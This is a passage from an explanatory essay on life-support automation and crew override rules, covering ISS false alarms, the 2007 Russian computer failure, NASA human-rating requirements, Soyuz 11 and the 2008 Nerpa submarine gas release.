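| Pressure loss | Closes valves to space, stops fans and gas feeds, calculates reserve time | Check their return craft for leaks, then search for the hole | Double-checks the crew's calculations |
| Smoke | Stops ventilation and oxygen; cuts power to an equipment rack if the smoke is inside it | Find the source with a gas analyser, cut its power, use an extinguisher | Helps to locate the source |
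| Ammonia from the cooling system | Raises the alarm and blocks airflow between modules | Put on masks, leave the American segment, close the hatches | Lowers the pressure in the cooling system |
| Other toxic release | Responds only after someone raises the alarm | Contain the spill or close off the module | Helps to plan the clean-up |

The crew lead the response to an emergency. Tobias and McMillan explain that an emergency may begin while the station is out of radio contact, so the crew's procedures cannot depend on help from Earth. In a fire, the commander decides whether to abandon the station, consulting Houston if possible. Ground controllers take on more of the work once the crew are safe, because restoring the equipment can be complicated.

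Software has the clearest advantage over the crew when the station loses pressure. NASA requires it to close every vent to space within 30 seconds of the alarm, and a crew member would need longer than that just to reach some of the valves. But the software cannot find or patch a hole, or judge whether a module is worth saving.

The level of automation also depends on who or what raises the alarm. The software stops the fans inside a module when a smoke detector there triggers the alarm. If a person raises it instead, Chen, Walker and Williams report that the fans keep running to carry smoke to the detectors and help locate its source.

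### Twenty fires that never happened

Chen, Walker and Williams counted at least 20 automatic responses to fire in the six years before their 2025 paper, all of them false alarms. Dust caused many of them. In weightlessness it floats into the detectors, which sense light scattered by particles and cannot distinguish dust from smoke. Faulty readings and misconfigured software caused others. The US software already requires three consecutive readings above the limit before it declares a fire.

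The station has produced smoke several times but has never had a fire. That makes a high proportion of false alarms nearly inevitable. If real fires occur r times a year, the detectors catch a fraction d of them, and false alarms occur f times a year, then

share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + f)

If one fire broke out every 25 years and the detectors never missed it, then at a rate of 20 false alarms in six years, about one alarm in 84 would be real. Halving the false alarms would only improve this to about one in 42.

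Responding to every alarm is still sensible if the response takes a few hours and a fire could kill everyone. But an abrupt shutdown can damage the oxygen generator, so a false fire alarm can weaken the air supply. To avoid this, controllers switch off smoke detectors during the weekly cleaning and other dusty work, and rely mainly on the crew to notice smoke. This is reasonable while the crew are awake and nearby, as long as someone remembers to switch the detectors on again.

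Protective programs can also trigger each other. During preparations for one spacewalk, the crew had lowered the airlock's pressure to 70 kPa when a false depressurisation alarm sounded. The software let air into the airlock so that anyone inside could get out. The rush of air stirred up dust, which set off the smoke detectors and a fire alarm. Engineers changed the software to ignore smoke detectors during a depressurisation response.

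An earlier version of the response turned off the valve assemblies that control cabin pressure, in case they were leaking air into space. Those assemblies also contained the station's most accurate pressure sensors, so turning them off removed the best evidence about a leak when the crew needed it. The current version restarts the assemblies instead. Each response made sense by itself, and testing each one alone would have missed both problems.

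### June 2007: a safeguard turns off the computers

The six computers that ran the Russian segment of the station failed in mid-June 2007, just after the crew of the docked shuttle Atlantis had installed two new solar wings. Three of the computers handled general control, including life support, and the other three handled navigation and steering. Each group had three computers so that it could keep working if one failed.

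*More Progress Made to Recover Space Station Computers* (2007), from the news site Space.com, describes the effects of the computer failure. The Russian oxygen generator and carbon dioxide scrubber stopped, and the temperature in the module that housed the computers rose to about 27°C. The station lost the use of its Russian thrusters and relied on American gyroscopes to hold its orientation, with help from the shuttle's thrusters. American equipment made up for some of the lost life support, and the lights, fans and radios kept working.

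Engineers first suspected that the new solar wings had disturbed the power supply. They then turned to the circuits that protect each computer from power surges. On Friday 15 June, the cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov bypassed these circuits with jumper cables, and *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station* reports that four of the six computers came back. The European Space Agency (ESA) had supplied the computers, and its *International Space Station* (2007) describes ESA engineers working on the problem with engineers from NASA and Russia. By the time *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash* was published, the solar wings no longer looked like the cause.

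Drawing on internal NASA reports, IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* identified condensation, rather than the surge protectors, as the root cause of the failure. It had corroded the connections of a power-monitoring unit meant to protect the computers. The corrosion short-circuited a line that carried the "off" command to all three computers in a group, in effect commanding them to shut down even though they were in working order.

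Three computers give much less protection when they share a part like this. If each fails with probability p in a given month, independently of the others, all three fail together with probability p³. If a shared part can also stop them all, with probability q, the total becomes roughly

p³ + q

Suppose each of three computers has a 1 per cent chance of failing independently (p), and a shared fault has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling them all (q). The chance that all three fail independently is one in a million, a thousand times smaller than the chance of a shared failure, so adding a fourth or even a tenth computer would make almost no difference. The station's real protection in 2007 was a second life support system, designed in another country, with different computers and different faults.

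The jumper cables worked as an override because they physically bypassed the faulty part. No software command could have rerouted the power, and the repair needed someone on board who could get behind the panels. They also left the computers without surge protection, but this was worth accepting to get the segment running again. The crew later built a moisture barrier from a spare reference book and grey tape, removed the cables and checked that the system worked without them.

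### January 2015: an ammonia leak that was not there

The American segment gets rid of its heat in two stages. Water circulates inside the modules and collects heat from the equipment. Outside, the water would freeze, so ammonia carries the heat to the radiators. The heat passes from the water to the ammonia in heat exchangers, where thin metal walls separate the two liquids. NASASpaceflight's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (2015) describes this system, which has ten heat exchangers.

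The ammonia is at high pressure and, if a wall breaks, can enter the water pipes, burst them and poison the cabin. NASA has no way to clean that much ammonia out of the air, so the crew could lose the whole American segment in a real leak. In 2012, NASA added software that detects a broken wall and raises the station's highest level of alarm. The software infers a leak from a sudden pressure change in the water pipes and a rising level in the tanks that absorb extra water, not from measurements of ammonia in the air.

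On the morning of 14 January 2015, the readings matched that pattern. The crew put on masks, and the three in the American segment joined their three Russian colleagues and closed the hatches behind them. One of the external ammonia loops, a water loop and equipment in four modules shut down, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015).

The crew then went back into the American laboratory but, according to The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015), had to leave a second time because rising air pressure suggested that ammonia might be escaping after all. Mission control in Houston had begun to doubt that there was a leak. NASASpaceflight's *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015) quotes controllers telling the crew that sensor faults, relay computers and thermal effects might have combined to look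 like "your classic ammonia leak".

At constant volume, air pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so warming a sealed module from 22°C to 23°C raises its pressure by 101/295, or about 0.34 kPa. Ammonia would have to make up roughly 3,400 parts per million of the air to raise the pressure as much. US workplace guidance treats 300 parts per million as immediately dangerous, and a leak that reached that level would raise the pressure only about as much as a tenth of a degree of warming. Shutting down cooling equipment lets air warm up, so the response to the first false sign may have helped to produce the second.

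Ground teams spent the day studying the readings and traced the alarm to an error in one of Node 2's relay computers, which pass data and commands between the equipment and the station's main computers. At 20:05 GMT, astronauts in masks opened the hatch, sampled the air and found no ammonia. According to The Moscow Times, this was about 11 hours after the alarm, but NASA's report gives the time of the alarm as 3:58 am in Houston, which is about ten hours before the hatch was opened.

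This was a measurement failure, and the most useful check was a direct sample of the air, which depended on neither the relay computer nor the pressure gauge. A chemical sensor in each module, connected separately from the cooling system, might have shown within minutes whether ammonia had leaked. It could also have raised false alarms, so the software would need a rule for what to do when the sensor and the cooling system's readings disagreed. Chen, Walker and Williams mention several false ammonia responses over the years, and in one case controllers had to disable a faulty sensor until the crew could replace it.

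### What a lifeboat changes

The crew's training tells them to assume that any unexplained toxic-air alarm means ammonia. They can afford that rule because obeying it is cheap. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm from ignoring a real one, and c the cost of leaving for nothing. Leaving is the better choice when

p·L > (1 − p)·c

If L is a thousand times c, the crew should leave even when p is only about 0.1 per cent. In 2015, c was a lost working day. The Russian segment had its own life support, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Toxic leak forces astronauts to evacuate space station module* (2015) notes that two Soyuz capsules were docked there as a last resort. Without a clean segment or a capsule to retreat to, c would be far larger, and a crew might reasonably demand better evidence before obeying the same software.

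The station's rapid pressure loss alarm sounds when pressure falls by 0.87 mmHg a minute or more, but controllers on the ground can detect a slow leak of 2 mmHg a day by following the trend. In 2019 they noticed such a leak, and eventually located it in a small transfer tunnel in the Russian segment. As part of the search, the crew released light scraps of material, watched where the air carried them and found cracks behind the equipment. Closing the tunnel's hatch contains the leak while engineers work on repairs.

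In early June 2026, Turner reported in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026) that astronauts had taken shelter as the station's leaks grew worse. A safe haven is any part of the station with breathable air and a clear path to the return craft. A slow leak doesn't require the crew to leave Earth orbit at once, but there is a small risk that a crack will widen suddenly. Sheltering beside their capsule lets the crew stay on the station while greatly reducing the time they would need to escape.

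China's Tiangong station had a gap in this protection in November 2025. Three astronauts were due to return on 5 November in their Shenzhou-20 capsule, but China's space agency postponed the flight because it suspected that debris had struck the capsule. Engineers found small cracks in a window and judged the capsule unfit to carry people home. The three returned on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had brought their replacements.

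The replacement crew, also three people, had only the damaged capsule for 11 days, until the empty Shenzhou-22 arrived on 25 November. To leave before then, they would have had to wait for people on the ground to launch another ship or risk re-entry with a cracked window. Tiangong's life support had not changed, but if an alarm had sounded that normally means "go to the capsule", the crew would have faced a much worse choice.

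The ISS software stops adding gas during a leak, but NASA's Orion capsule has no separate lifeboat, so its designers chose a different response. Tobias and McMillan explain that Orion's software adds oxygen as the air escapes, then keeps adding gas to hold the cabin at about 55 kPa for up to an hour. The crew use that time to put on their spacesuits, which can support them for the six days it may take to get home, and don't try to find the hole. Software copied from the ISS would stop adding gas and leave them less time to put on the suits.

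## NASA's rule that crews must be able to override automation

NASA will not certify a spacecraft to carry people unless the crew can override its automation. For example, if a faulty pressure reading made Orion's software start adding gas to the cabin, the crew would need a way to stop it. The rule has an exception, and for life support it matters a great deal who decides when that exception applies.

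### Human rating

Human rating is NASA's process for establishing that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29; NASA, 2023) covers the engineering side. A human-rated system must meet the crew's needs, make good use of their abilities, control hazards "with sufficient certainty" and allow the crew to recover safely from an emergency. This definition of a safe ship therefore includes the crew's ability to intervene.

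NASA took the standard's requirements unchanged from an older directive and left many of the experts' comments for a later revision. That revision has not appeared, and NASA's *8000* series list of safety standards still shows the first edition. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) gives nearly the same rules for systems that go beyond low Earth orbit, other than Orion and its rocket. NASA's human-system standard has its own section on automation, which dates from 2023. The July 2026 revision made no material change to the automation rules.

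### Control from inside and from Earth

Under requirement 4.4.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return to Earth. A catastrophe means a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the ship that could lead to either. NASA suggests that if a computer can control a valve, designers could give the crew the same control. But nobody could work an engine's propellant valves one by one, so a throttle that moves many valves together is acceptable.

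In life support, a set point is the equivalent of a throttle. A crew member who raises the oxygen target relies on the underlying control loop to carry out the change, so adjusting the target won't help if that loop has failed. Under Requirement 4.4.1, each programme decides which lower levels of the system the crew should be able to control directly.

Requirement 4.4.3 gives people elsewhere, usually in mission control, the same abilities under the same three conditions. They may need these abilities when the crew are unavailable or have moved to another vehicle. The standard does not specify whose command takes precedence if the two groups conflict, for example if mission control opens a valve and the crew close it.

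Under Requirement 4.3.9, any function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to run autonomously. In this standard, "autonomous" means independent of Earth, not necessarily of the crew, so astronauts turning valves by hand behind the Moon would count as operating autonomously. NASA's *HR-39*, a page in its software handbook, says the ship must also be able to make itself safe when the crew are absent or incapacitated.

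Bayt allows crews to rely partly on Earth for slowly developing hazards when a return ship is present, because the crew can leave. This allowance does not apply on the way to Mars because there is no such ship.

Together, these rules require the software to keep an unconscious crew alive and to let a conscious crew override it. A crew short of oxygen may still be able to press buttons but no longer think clearly. If the software could declare them unfit, it could get around every override. A better starting point is the requirement in NASA's human-system standard that automation keep operating safely when it prompts a person to take over and nobody does. The software then stays in control if the crew doesn't respond, but it must still follow their commands, so a confused crew can still give a fatal one.

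### When the software itself is the hazard

In requirement 4.3.5, NASA calls for a way to limit the damage when critical software behaves dangerously, because it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never do so.

The worst case, according to Bayt, is that several computers running the same program all meet the same unexpected condition at once, such as a division by zero. Backup computers don't help because they all fail together, and restarting them may be the only fix. Designers can provide a different system that does the same job, show that the software will recover in time, or accept the risk and justify it in writing. Bayt calls the flight phases in which recovery would take too long "blackout zones".

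Most life support functions are outside those zones. A ten-minute restart would do little harm in the example cabin, which has four hours before carbon dioxide reaches NASA's limit, but it would be too slow to help with the stuck vent that empties a capsule in 17 seconds.

Restarting a program can fix a crash but not a badly chosen goal, because the same goal loads again. A second program written by a different team may not help either. If both teams work from a specification that requires only a cabin pressure of 101 kPa, both programs will keep adding nitrogen while the oxygen runs down. A crew member with an oxygen meter and a hand valve can detect and correct the problem without relying on that specification. This is probably the best reason to give the crew an override even when the software is very reliable.

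### The exception

Under requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to manually override higher-level software, including automated aborts and changes of mode or configuration, when the switch to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

Some exception is reasonable. When the space station's carbon dioxide scrubber swaps its two beds, for example, the valves have to move in the right order. Cutting off the controller halfway through could leave a path open from the cabin to space. But the danger ends once the valves stop moving, so the crew may have to wait only a minute for control.

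According to NASA, the programme building the spacecraft and the agency's Technical Authorities decide how to implement the rule. The Technical Authorities are specialists funded independently of the programme. The decision goes into the spacecraft's certification plan, so people make it before the flight, when they have time to debate it.

They could also hand part of it to the software. An interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions, could check the ship's state whenever the crew ask for control and block the switch to manual control if it looked dangerous. Nothing in 4.4.2 forbids this, and it would be more precise than a blanket ban because it would block the override only at dangerous moments.

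Crews use an override when they think the software has misread the situation. If the interlock that can block the override uses the same readings as the software, it will tend to be wrong at the same times. Suppose a failed sensor reports a vacuum in the next module, where someone is working. The software closes the ventilation valves between the modules. When the crew try to open them, the interlock blocks the command because opening the valves to a vacuum would empty the cabin of air.

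A hatch that opens towards the crew avoids this problem. With normal air on the crew's side and a vacuum on the other, the air pushes on each square metre of the hatch with a force of about 101,000 newtons, the weight of roughly ten tonnes, so nobody can pull it open. If the sensor wrongly indicates a vacuum, the hatch opens normally, because the interlock responds to the actual pressure without a program having to interpret it.

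The wording has another weakness, which is that it considers only one of the two risks. Let m be the probability of a catastrophe if the crew take over, and a the probability if the automation stays in control. The crew should take over when

m < a

If m is 10 per cent and a is 50 per cent, the crew should take over. But the exception as worded depends only on m, and 10 per cent is far from a guarantee that the switch "will not cause" a catastrophe. Designers may not notice the omission of a if they picture the automation working properly, because a is then close to zero. They should work out both numbers assuming the software is wrong, since that is when someone will use the override.

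A design team can also exempt itself from this rule. NASA's explanation says the crew have this control as long as switching to manual is "feasible", which it isn't in a habitat built without simple control loops beneath the supervisor. NASA's human-system standard warns against relying on automation so heavily that people cannot run the system by hand if it fails, but this warning is in the introduction to the automation section, not in the numbered requirements.

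One of those requirements is that people must be able to safely override and shut down automated systems. It has no exception for cases where handing over control is dangerous, but the whole section stops applying when time to effect is too short for a person to intervene successfully. Designers can't use that exemption for a scrubber fault that leaves hours to respond. They could still argue that the handover would be dangerous, but with hours available they should be able to design a safe one.

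### Why launch aborts are automatic

During a launch, NASA requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because the failure would take effect too quickly to wait for a person. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start an abort as well, since NASA expects them to have more data than the automatic system. Three crewed launch vehicles, a space shuttle and two Soyuz, failed catastrophically during ascent or on the pad. Both Soyuz crews survived because of their abort systems.

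The override rule also covers automated aborts, so the crew must be able to block one unless taking control would itself be catastrophic. In practice, they may not have time to block it.

The station's software closes the vents during a depressurisation for the same reason, but a habitat runs for much longer than a launch. Suppose an automatic response triggers falsely once every 1,000 hours. The chance of a false trigger during a nine-minute ascent is about 0.015 per cent, but a crew should expect about four false triggers over 180 days.

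A successful abort also returns the crew to Earth, while an unnecessary shutdown of the air system leaves them in the same habitat with less working equipment. Letting life support software act without the crew's approval can be justified when a failure would take effect before they could respond, but on a long voyage they need to be able to reverse most of what it does.

### Choosing from the computer's options

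NASA's rule on steering is stricter than its general override rule. The crew must be able to control the ship's flight path and orientation manually, except early in a launch, when following the guidance is the only safe course. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the guidance software and send commands straight to the flight control system. The most robust arrangement gives them an independent flight control system. NASA says that letting them choose only among options the guidance offers is "not a valid implementation of manual control".

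The remark appears in the explanation of a requirement about flight, and no NASA rule extends it to life support. Much of the reasoning still applies, because life support software, like faulty flight guidance, can leave the right option off its list. If the software mistakes a drifting carbon dioxide sensor for a worn scrubber, it might suggest starting the second scrubber, reducing exercise or replacing a filter, but it would not suggest checking the sensor. The onboard advisory systems planned for Mars missions would rank options for the crew and could have the same fault.

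NASA requires decision aids to explain their suggestions and to alert the crew to problems the aids can't handle. The second requirement helps only if the software can detect those problems. In the sensor example, it would instead confidently explain the wrong diagnosis.

Controlling cabin air manually is easier in one way than landing a spacecraft manually, because the air changes slowly and doesn't need constant attention. In the example cabin, four people take about 13 hours to lower the inspired oxygen from the top of NASA's target range to the bottom. Someone with a meter and a hand valve could keep it within that range by adding about 1.7 kg of oxygen twice a day.

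Giving the crew manual control of air is harder in another way, because some combinations of valve positions would kill everyone. NASA accepts that certain settings must stay off limits to the crew for safety. This is compatible with the rule on steering as long as the limits come from the equipment, as with a hatch that nobody can pull open against a vacuum. The same doesn't hold when software generates the list of choices, because the software's mistakes then restrict what the crew can do.

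For water, a restricted set of options is less dangerous. Four people need at least 10 litres a day, so a separate 100-litre tank with its own tap gives them ten days to deal with a bad treatment decision. They would also need a test kit that works without the plant's software, because contaminated water can look and taste normal.

NASA's overview of human rating lists the ability to override automation among the human-system requirements needed to keep people safe, but lists direct control of cabin pressure, temperature, humidity, ventilation and oxygen among those that mainly improve performance. The requirement for air control also doesn't mention carbon dioxide. Requirement 4.4.1 partly makes up for this because it calls for crew control wherever that would prevent a catastrophe, but someone has to show that it would.

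### Soyuz 11

On 30 June 1971, Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev were returning from Salyut 1, the first space station. When their capsule separated from the rest of Soyuz 11, about 168 km up, the shock of the separation charges opened a valve meant to let in outside air shortly before landing. The cabin pressure fell to zero within 212 seconds.

The cosmonauts could close the valve by hand, but it was hard to reach from their seats. Histories of the Soviet inquiry give different figures, but they generally put the time needed to close it at up to a minute and the time the crew could still work at less than that, perhaps only 15 or 20 seconds. Patsayev may have died trying to close it.

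With those figures, the crew would have run out of time even if they had noticed the leak and identified the valve instantly, so a better alarm or more training would not have saved them. If they had 20 seconds and needed ten to find the source, they would have had only ten left to close the valve.

An override can fail in the same way, although the accident did not involve software taking control from the crew. The valve had a working manual control, and a designer could have truthfully reported that it did. An automatic powered valve could have closed within seconds, but the crew would then have needed a way to open it after landing, in case the automation kept it shut when they wanted fresh air.

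The Soviet Union reduced the crew to two so that both could wear pressure suits. NASA's standard is inconsistent about how to count that protection. It gives suits worn during re-entry as an example of "dissimilar redundancy", a backup that works differently from the main system. But under the next requirement, launch and entry suits are emergency equipment and do not count towards a ship's tolerance of failures. The second rule is safer because it stops designers from using the suits to justify a valve that one shock can open.

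### What a working override needs

The crew need a measurement that does not come through the software they may have to overrule. Otherwise they cannot tell whether to intervene, or whether their command worked. The human-system standard requires displays of pressure, temperature, humidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, a web version of one chapter, also requires a display to show when its data are old or missing. That warning would catch a sensor that has stopped sending data, but not one that keeps sending wrong numbers. Comparing the display with a handheld meter would reveal that error.

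The command also needs its own route to the equipment. NASA gives the example of two different backup systems whose power runs through the same conduit, so one cut disables both. The human-system standard requires a way to start emergency responses without a display, such as a fixed button on a panel, but it doesn't require a similar button to stop them. A stop button seems just as useful, given the space station's record of false fire alarms.

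"Enough time" should be a number that engineers can test. For example, NASA's standard requires that when a crew member asks the system to pause a commanded change in cabin pressure, the system must stop the change within one pound per square inch. At the fastest rate the standard allows for larger changes, 13.5 pounds per square inch per minute, this gives the system about 4.4 seconds. The general override requirement has no such figure. Designers could set one for each hazard by subtracting the time people need to notice and decide from the time to effect, then testing whether a tired crew can meet it.

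The override test should start from wherever the crew might be. NASA requires that they can reach emergency equipment without tools, in the time available, and in spacesuits if they may be wearing them. If the crew close the hatch on a module because of toxic gas, they can no longer reach a valve inside it, so they need a second control for it outside.

Controls that are quick to use are also easy to use by accident. NASA requires the ship to survive at least one unintended action by anyone operating it, including people on the ground, even when a part has already failed. Hazardous or irreversible commands need confirmation, but if the confirmation appears on a screen, the override depends on the software again. A hinged cover over a switch does the same job mechanically, and lifting it on purpose takes about a second. If someone knocks the cover open one day in 100 and independently hits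 the switch one day in 100, both will happen on about one day in 10,000.

People also have to know who is in control. NASA requires automation to show whether a person or the software is supposed to do a task, and mentions close calls in spaceflight when people acted late. Confusion over which console controlled the steering contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. However, NASA's overview does not list this requirement among those necessary for human rating.

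Finally, the crew need a stable state to switch the system to. NASA's automation rules mention protective stops, after which only a person may restart an autonomous robot. Stopping suits a robot arm, but life support has to return to its simple control loops instead.

If those loops have failed too, the crew can use lithium hydroxide canisters, which work by this reaction:

2LiOH + CO₂ → Li₂CO₃ + H₂O

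Removing a kilogram of carbon dioxide uses up about 1.1 kg of lithium hydroxide, so four people need at least 4.4 kg a day. A six-day return from the Moon would take about 26 kg, which a capsule can carry. A 200-day trip to Mars would take nearly 900 kg, not counting the canisters. A Mars crew who shut down their scrubber's software would probably have to repair the software, or learn to run the scrubber by hand, before the lithium hydroxide ran out.

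## The gas release aboard the submarine Nerpa

On the evening of 8 November 2008, the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on its first underwater trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-suppression system released gas into the forward compartments. There was no fire. Twenty people died, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that another 38 were poisoned.

NASA's override rule is about crews who need to stop their software. On the Nerpa, if the prosecutors were right, the danger was instead that a single sailor could make the equipment release the gas. The controller was conventional automation rather than AI. It compared readings with fixed limits, had no plan or model of the crew, and could not detect that people were asleep under the nozzles.

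### From sensor to nozzle

Russian submarines carry two fire-fighting systems. According to Energy Daily, foam is used for local fires and gas for a fire that fills a compartment. Each compartment has its own station for the gas system, known by the Russian initials LOKh. The station can feed that compartment or the one next to it, so the crew can release gas into a burning compartment from outside it.

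Older versions of the system released gas only when someone on watch gave the command. The Nerpa's new version could also release it automatically in any compartment where it detected smoke or heat. *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008), in the Polish defence magazine Altair, reports that local consoles duplicated the central one for their own part of the boat. A five-digit code protected each local console, but during the trials someone had pencilled the codes on the equipment.

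A light and a siren should warn the crew before the system releases the gas. Everyone in the compartment then puts on a portable breathing set or plugs into a fixed breathing post, and stays on it for the half hour or so that ventilation takes. Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine captain, explained in an article by the environmental group Bellona (2008) that the gas can't be stopped quickly once it starts. An override therefore has to work before the release, and the siren has to sound early enough for someone to use it.

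### Why the gas is dangerous to breathe

The intended agent was dibromotetrafluoroethane, a halon, which Russian reports call freon. It boils at 47°C, so it sprays out as a liquid and chills whatever it touches as it evaporates. Some of the victims had frostbite in their lungs.

Most accounts say that the gas displaced the oxygen, but in a sealed compartment this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the gas raises the total pressure in the example cabin by 10 per cent, from 760 to 836 mmHg, and no air escapes. The oxygen fraction falls from 21 to 19.1 per cent, and by the formula used earlier

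inspired oxygen = (836 − 47) × 0.191 ≈ 151 mmHg,

which is almost exactly what it was before. Oxygen runs short only if the gas pushes air out of the compartment or pools in one place. Pooling is plausible here, because the vapour is about nine times as heavy as air and some people were lying directly beneath the stream.

Halons put out flames mainly by interrupting the chemical reactions of burning, so they can work at concentrations that leave plenty of oxygen. At higher concentrations, the vapour on the Nerpa also acts as a narcotic, causing excitement, then confusion and lethargy, and finally suffocation. The danger therefore depends heavily on the dose. Koroliuk (2011), in *Nerpa vs Chakra*, alleges that the submarine's system fed gas into one compartment from three stations at once, where a single portion would have put out a fire. Koroliuk, a retired submariner, also hints at a plot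 against the Indian navy, which was due to lease the boat, so his allegation about the gas needs better support than he gives it, though a survivor did describe a second wave of gas.

### Two or three minutes

Nikitin estimated that people had two to three minutes to put on a breathing set. That is enough for a trained sailor who is awake and has a set at hand. But at half past eight in the evening many people were in their bunks, and they had to wake, understand the siren, find a set and make it work.

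They may have had even less time. Digges (2008) collected the survivors' first interviews. Viktor Rivk, a shipyard worker, recalled that the gas came immediately after a siren, while the seaman Denis Kashevarov and another survivor, Sergei Anshakov, said the siren came after the gas. If Kashevarov and Anshakov were right, the people aboard had already lost some of the time the siren was supposed to give them.

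The boat was also overcrowded, with 208 people aboard instead of the usual 73. Of these, 81 were sailors and 127 came from the shipyards. There weren't enough bunks, and Bellona (2011) notes that the civilians were sleeping in the bow compartment. When the system triggered, it sealed two forward compartments with people inside.

Seventeen civilians and three sailors died, about 13 per cent of the civilians and under 4 per cent of the sailors. Inexperience probably explains some of this difference. A retired captain, Nikolai Markovtsev, complained that shipyard staff walk through a submarine as they would through their plant, without breathing kits. Koroliuk adds that users must first breathe out into the mask to start the set, which a novice could easily forget. But the civilians also slept where the gas came in, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each factor contributed.

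The evidence about the sets conflicts. An official on the investigating commission said there were enough for everyone, and Rivk said that almost everyone in his section had one. Other survivors said that some sets failed within minutes, and press reports described bodies still wearing them. A count of the sets would not have shown whether people could use them.

The commander, Dmitry Lavrentyev, surfaced the submarine and ventilated it. Koroliuk says the crew got 40 people onto the deck, then spent ten hours in protective suits bringing the submarine home. According to him, prosecutors faulted Lavrentyev for ventilating because it violated damage-control instructions written for boats without automatic fire-fighting. If so, the instructions were outdated for the Nerpa, and a commander who followed them might have lost more people.

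### A sailor, a console or a bad batch of gas

Five days after the accident, investigators announced that a sailor had set off the system without permission and had confessed. He was Dmitry Grobov, who had been on watch. In a second article, Digges cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant, in which an anonymous source said Grobov had entered a false temperature for the living quarters. Altair gives the figures as 78°C instead of the actual 30°C. Other Russian reports add that Grobov was bored and thought the console was disconnected, and that he approved the gas release when the console prompted him.

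The best physical evidence for this was the boat's data recorder. Kommersant's source said it showed the temperature rising sharply "all of a sudden", after which the system reacted as programmed. A real fire would be unlikely to begin with a jump of 48 degrees. But the recorder stored the number that reached the controller, so it would show the same jump if a sensor or the software had failed. Only a separate record of keystrokes could show whether someone had typed in the false temperature, and none of the published accounts mentions one.

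Grobov nevertheless pleaded not guilty, according to TASS, and Koroliuk says colleagues suspected that he had confessed under pressure. Former submariners told Kommersant that he had more likely made a mistake while carrying out an officer's order. An official on the commission was puzzled because only senior officers were supposed to have access to the system, which required several levels of confirmation. The pencilled codes would partly explain how Grobov got access.

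People suspected the equipment partly because of its history. Construction of the submarine began in 1991 and then stopped for about 15 years, and Nikitin pointed out that rubber seals and gaskets could perish in that time. A shipyard engineer said the new system had already malfunctioned while the boat was preparing for sea. Koroliuk quotes a newspaper report that a similar incident happened at the quay after the accident, and that people there blamed this later incident on software. He also says that the labels were in English, which the crew did not read, and that the new software could release gas without approval from the central control post. However, the state news agency RIA Novosti quoted an unnamed commission official as saying that the system had been in working order.

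If a maintenance record confirmed a repeat release while Grobov was nowhere near the console, that would be strong evidence of a fault. Even without such a record, the case against Grobov is partly a case against the design, because the console should not have let one bored sailor flood a dormitory with gas.

The third explanation concerns the gas. TASS reports that the victims breathed both freon and tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent that Koroliuk calls by an old name, "carbon dichloride". US workplace guidance treats 150 parts per million of it as immediately dangerous. Reaching that concentration in 100 cubic metres of air takes about 15 litres of vapour, or roughly 100 grams. A fire-suppression system releases tens or hundreds of kilograms of agent, so even a small fraction of solvent would be enough to reach it.

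Shipyard workers made the same charge in an open letter in May 2011, according to RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013). Lavrentyev's lawyer accused the investigators of not wanting to find out why the tanks held a cheap poison. Contamination could explain why so many people died, though not why the valves opened. Accidental releases had happened before on Russian submarines, usually without deaths. In 1977, by Nikitin's account, a watch officer set off the gas in his own compartment, jumped into the next one and shut the door behind him. He was alone and awake, though, so we can't infer much about the quality of the gas from his escape.

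### Two acquittals

Prosecutors charged Grobov with causing death by negligence and Lavrentyev with abuse of authority for failing to train his crew on the new equipment. Lavrentyev faced up to ten years in prison. According to Koroliuk, the head of the navy had ordered the training cut short, and Lavrentyev was charged for obeying that order.

The first trial ran for four months behind closed doors. The jury acquitted both men in September 2011 (TASS dates the verdict to the 30th, RIA Novosti to the 14th), and the court entered its judgment on 14 October. TASS later reported that the court had also refused the families compensation. Prosecutors and relatives of the dead both appealed, according to TASS. On 3 May 2012 the military panel of Russia's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal.

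The retrial opened in July, but the court did not seat a jury and begin hearing evidence until December. Days before the verdict, a rear admiral claimed that investigators were hiding a video that cleared the crew, and officials denied that it existed. On 26 April 2013 the second jury unanimously acquitted both men. Prosecutors promised another appeal and told TASS that the jurors had not properly understood the case and had been influenced by the defence lawyers' media campaign. The acquittals stood. *Трагедия без виновных* ("A Tragedy Without Culprits"), a later history by the Vladivostok news agency PrimaMedia, records that the commander's case ended in acquittal and that nobody was punished.

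The first jury found that investigators had not proved that the "human factor" set off the system. That finding doesn't establish that the console or its software failed. After two trials the cause was still unresolved, and Tamara Fishich, whose husband died on board, complained that the court had again failed to name anyone responsible.

### How merchant ships handle carbon dioxide

Cargo ships have lived with a similar hazard for decades, because many of them protect their engine rooms with carbon dioxide. The usual design quantity is 40 per cent of the room's volume. For a space of 100 cubic metres this is about 71 kg, and if none of it leaked out, the carbon dioxide pressure would reach

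(71,000 / 44) × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 39,600 pascals,

or nearly 300 mmHg. That is about a hundred times NASA's limit, and it would take the four people in the example cabin almost 18 days to exhale as much. Anyone left inside loses consciousness very quickly.

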